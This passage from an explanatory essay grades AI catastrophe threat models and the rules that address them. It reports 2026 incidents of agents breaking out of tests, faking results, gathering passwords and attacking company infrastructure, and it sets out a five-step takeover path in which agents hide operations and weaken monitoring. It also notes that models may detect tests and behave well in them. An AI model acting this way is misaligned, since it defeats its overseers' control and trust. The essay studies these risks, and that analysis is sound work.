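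This threat model is at Level 3, and its warning has proved correct for small-scale harm. The incidents were not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

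It is less clear whether the same thing would happen in ordinary use, or on a scale that does serious harm. OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards in its products. When it later repeated them with ChatGPT's usual set-up and instructions, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims. They spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of activity, and let the company redact confidential details, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

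Better monitoring will help only if people act on what it finds. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

### From a break-in to a takeover

A break-in at one company falls far short of a loss of human control. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the source of the 5% estimate, is the best-known attempt to set out the whole path to that outcome.

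| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation well enough to gain power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
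| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The first two steps look much less doubtful than they did in 2022. Treating both as certain and keeping the other four figures also gives about 10%, without any new evidence that AI systems seek power.

In 2023, Hadshar found strong conceptual arguments for expecting some AI systems to seek power, but no public example of a system that had done so in pursuit of misaligned goals. Hadshar called the case as a whole "concerning but inconclusive". The agents that collected passwords for their group in July 2026 are a small example of such behavior, although their aim was to pass a test.

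One of the investigators has since described a more specific path. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, suggests that a takeover could begin inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation on the company's computers.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company develops them.
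4. The company hands over more and more work to these models, until the agents control its operations and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the agents seize power.

The first step has the most support. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to remove. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In August Cotra thought agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation within about six months. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are becoming harder to oversee. This is evidence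 about whether anybody would notice, not about whether a takeover will happen.

The last step is the weakest because "seizing power" is a filler term of the kind Craver warned about, which stands for a process that nobody has described. Readers of Cotra's post asked what the mechanism would be. One listed possibilities from biological weapons to a sudden robot coup, but thought that most would not be available within six months. Cotra also writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. But nobody knows how much more a takeover would require, or whether the remaining progress would be as easy as the progress so far.

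Another reader suggested more simply that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the examiner were useful ways to do it. This fits the evidence from July well, since the agents tried to fool an automated scorer but made little effort to hide from people. It isn't very reassuring, because Omohundro's argument applies even if an AI doesn't want power for its own sake. But the explanation does make the problem look easier to fix, since developers can reward agents for admitting that a task is impossible.

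The path also depends on people failing to respond. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A hidden operation would have to survive that kind of response or avoid provoking it. The threat model is at Level 2 for now, and its early steps have better support than they had in 2023.

### Losing influence by degrees

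*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people might also lose control of their future without any AI escaping confinement. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and governments, armies and publishers do the same. Each decision may be sensible, but institutions have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and one that holds back from using AI for their sake may lose out to its competitors. Eventually people cannot recover their influence, because no one needs their labour or the other things they could once withhold.

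The first step is already happening in some kinds of work, including software development at AI companies. The step from not needing people to not serving them is doubtful, because democracies spend heavily on children and pensioners, who do little paid work. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners vote and children have working parents. They can also point out that states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil.

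AI might also make people more powerful, for instance by helping them understand what their government is doing, so the direction of its net effect on human influence is uncertain, as it was for aircraft exhaust and ozone. The threat model is at Level 2, but it ranks below the others in one practical respect, because nobody has agreed what to measure. Keeling could track carbon dioxide in parts per million for decades before the warming was clear. Human influence has no such unit, and no single event would show that people had lost too much of it.

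### What would change these grades

| Threat model | Would raise its standing | Would lower its standing | Action it supports now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and biological weapons | Beginners with current models finish the core tasks several times as often as those without | A larger trial with current models again finds little difference | Filters on models, and repeated trials |
| Agents outside their limits | Agents with normal safeguards cause a serious break-in | Agents with impossible tasks reliably stop or ask for help | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and compulsory incident reports |
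| Takeover | Agents keep a hidden operation going while staff are searching for it | Outside experts repeatedly try to get agents to set one up, and fail | Independent investigations, tested ways to shut agents down, and pauses in training until safeguards pass a test |
| Gradual loss of influence | Governments that rely less on people's work become less responsive to them | Public influence holds up where AI has replaced much of the work | Agreed measurements, and enough trained staff to take work back |

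Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a dangerous model may detect the test and behave well. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would attack its developer's systems in real use. Suppose also that such a model fails 90% of the tests it does not detect, and that a safe model always passes. If the model passes a test it cannot detect, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model detects four in five tests and behaves well in those, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. Research on making tests realistic, or on telling when a model has detected one, could therefore be worth more than many further tests of the usual kind.

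The pauses in the table are temporary. Giving up more capable AI permanently would deprive people of far more, so it would take stronger evidence to justify.

### What the rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a mechanism. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the code's four main risks as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must write scenarios for each risk they identify and model the "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". The code in effect requires Level 2, along with estimates of probability and severity.

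California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, instead names harms and sets a minimum size. It applies to risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
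- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. They mainly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. A company that sets such a threshold specifies one step toward harm and assumes the other steps could happen, which is reasonable when the safeguards impose little burden.

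Thresholds work only if outsiders can tell when a company has crossed one and what it then has to do. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this and says the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

The incidents of July 2026 exposed a different gap. They happened during safety tests, but the rules, though written with loss of control in mind, focused more on models that companies had already released. This was a small-scale case of anticipating the right harm but the wrong path to it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was assessing the two companies' replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *'AI must remain under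 human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

Gradual loss of influence fits these rules worst. SB 53 requires a single incident, and developers usually test for abilities that might lead to a sudden loss of control. A company could comply with every threshold while the gradual loss continued.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" common to all these threats. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too slowly may expose people to harm, but those that act without understanding the technology may design bad policies (Government Transformation, *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating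 capabilities*).

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how the dilemma arises. They finished it in August 2025 and published it the following February, which is quick for a randomized trial, but by then companies had released better models. Repeating the trial with those models would have taken many more months, and the new results would also have been out of date. Chemists studying ozone had an easier time in this respect, because a CFC-11 molecule was the same in 1987 as in 1974, so their measurements stayed valid while they worked out what the measurements meant.

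Some evidence about AI stays relevant for longer because it concerns people and organisations more than models. Beginners will probably continue to find sterile technique difficult to learn from text. OpenAI's failure to act on what its staff saw in May 2026 is a lesson about how companies handle warnings internally, and it will still apply to the next model. Such evidence can support rules on reporting and investigation that do not need rewriting with every release.

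Governments and companies can also decide in advance how they will respond to a particular observation. OpenAI now tells staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An organization can adopt a rule like that without first agreeing on how likely a takeover is. But someone must have chosen the right thing to monitor, and the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught the July break-in was not running on those tests.
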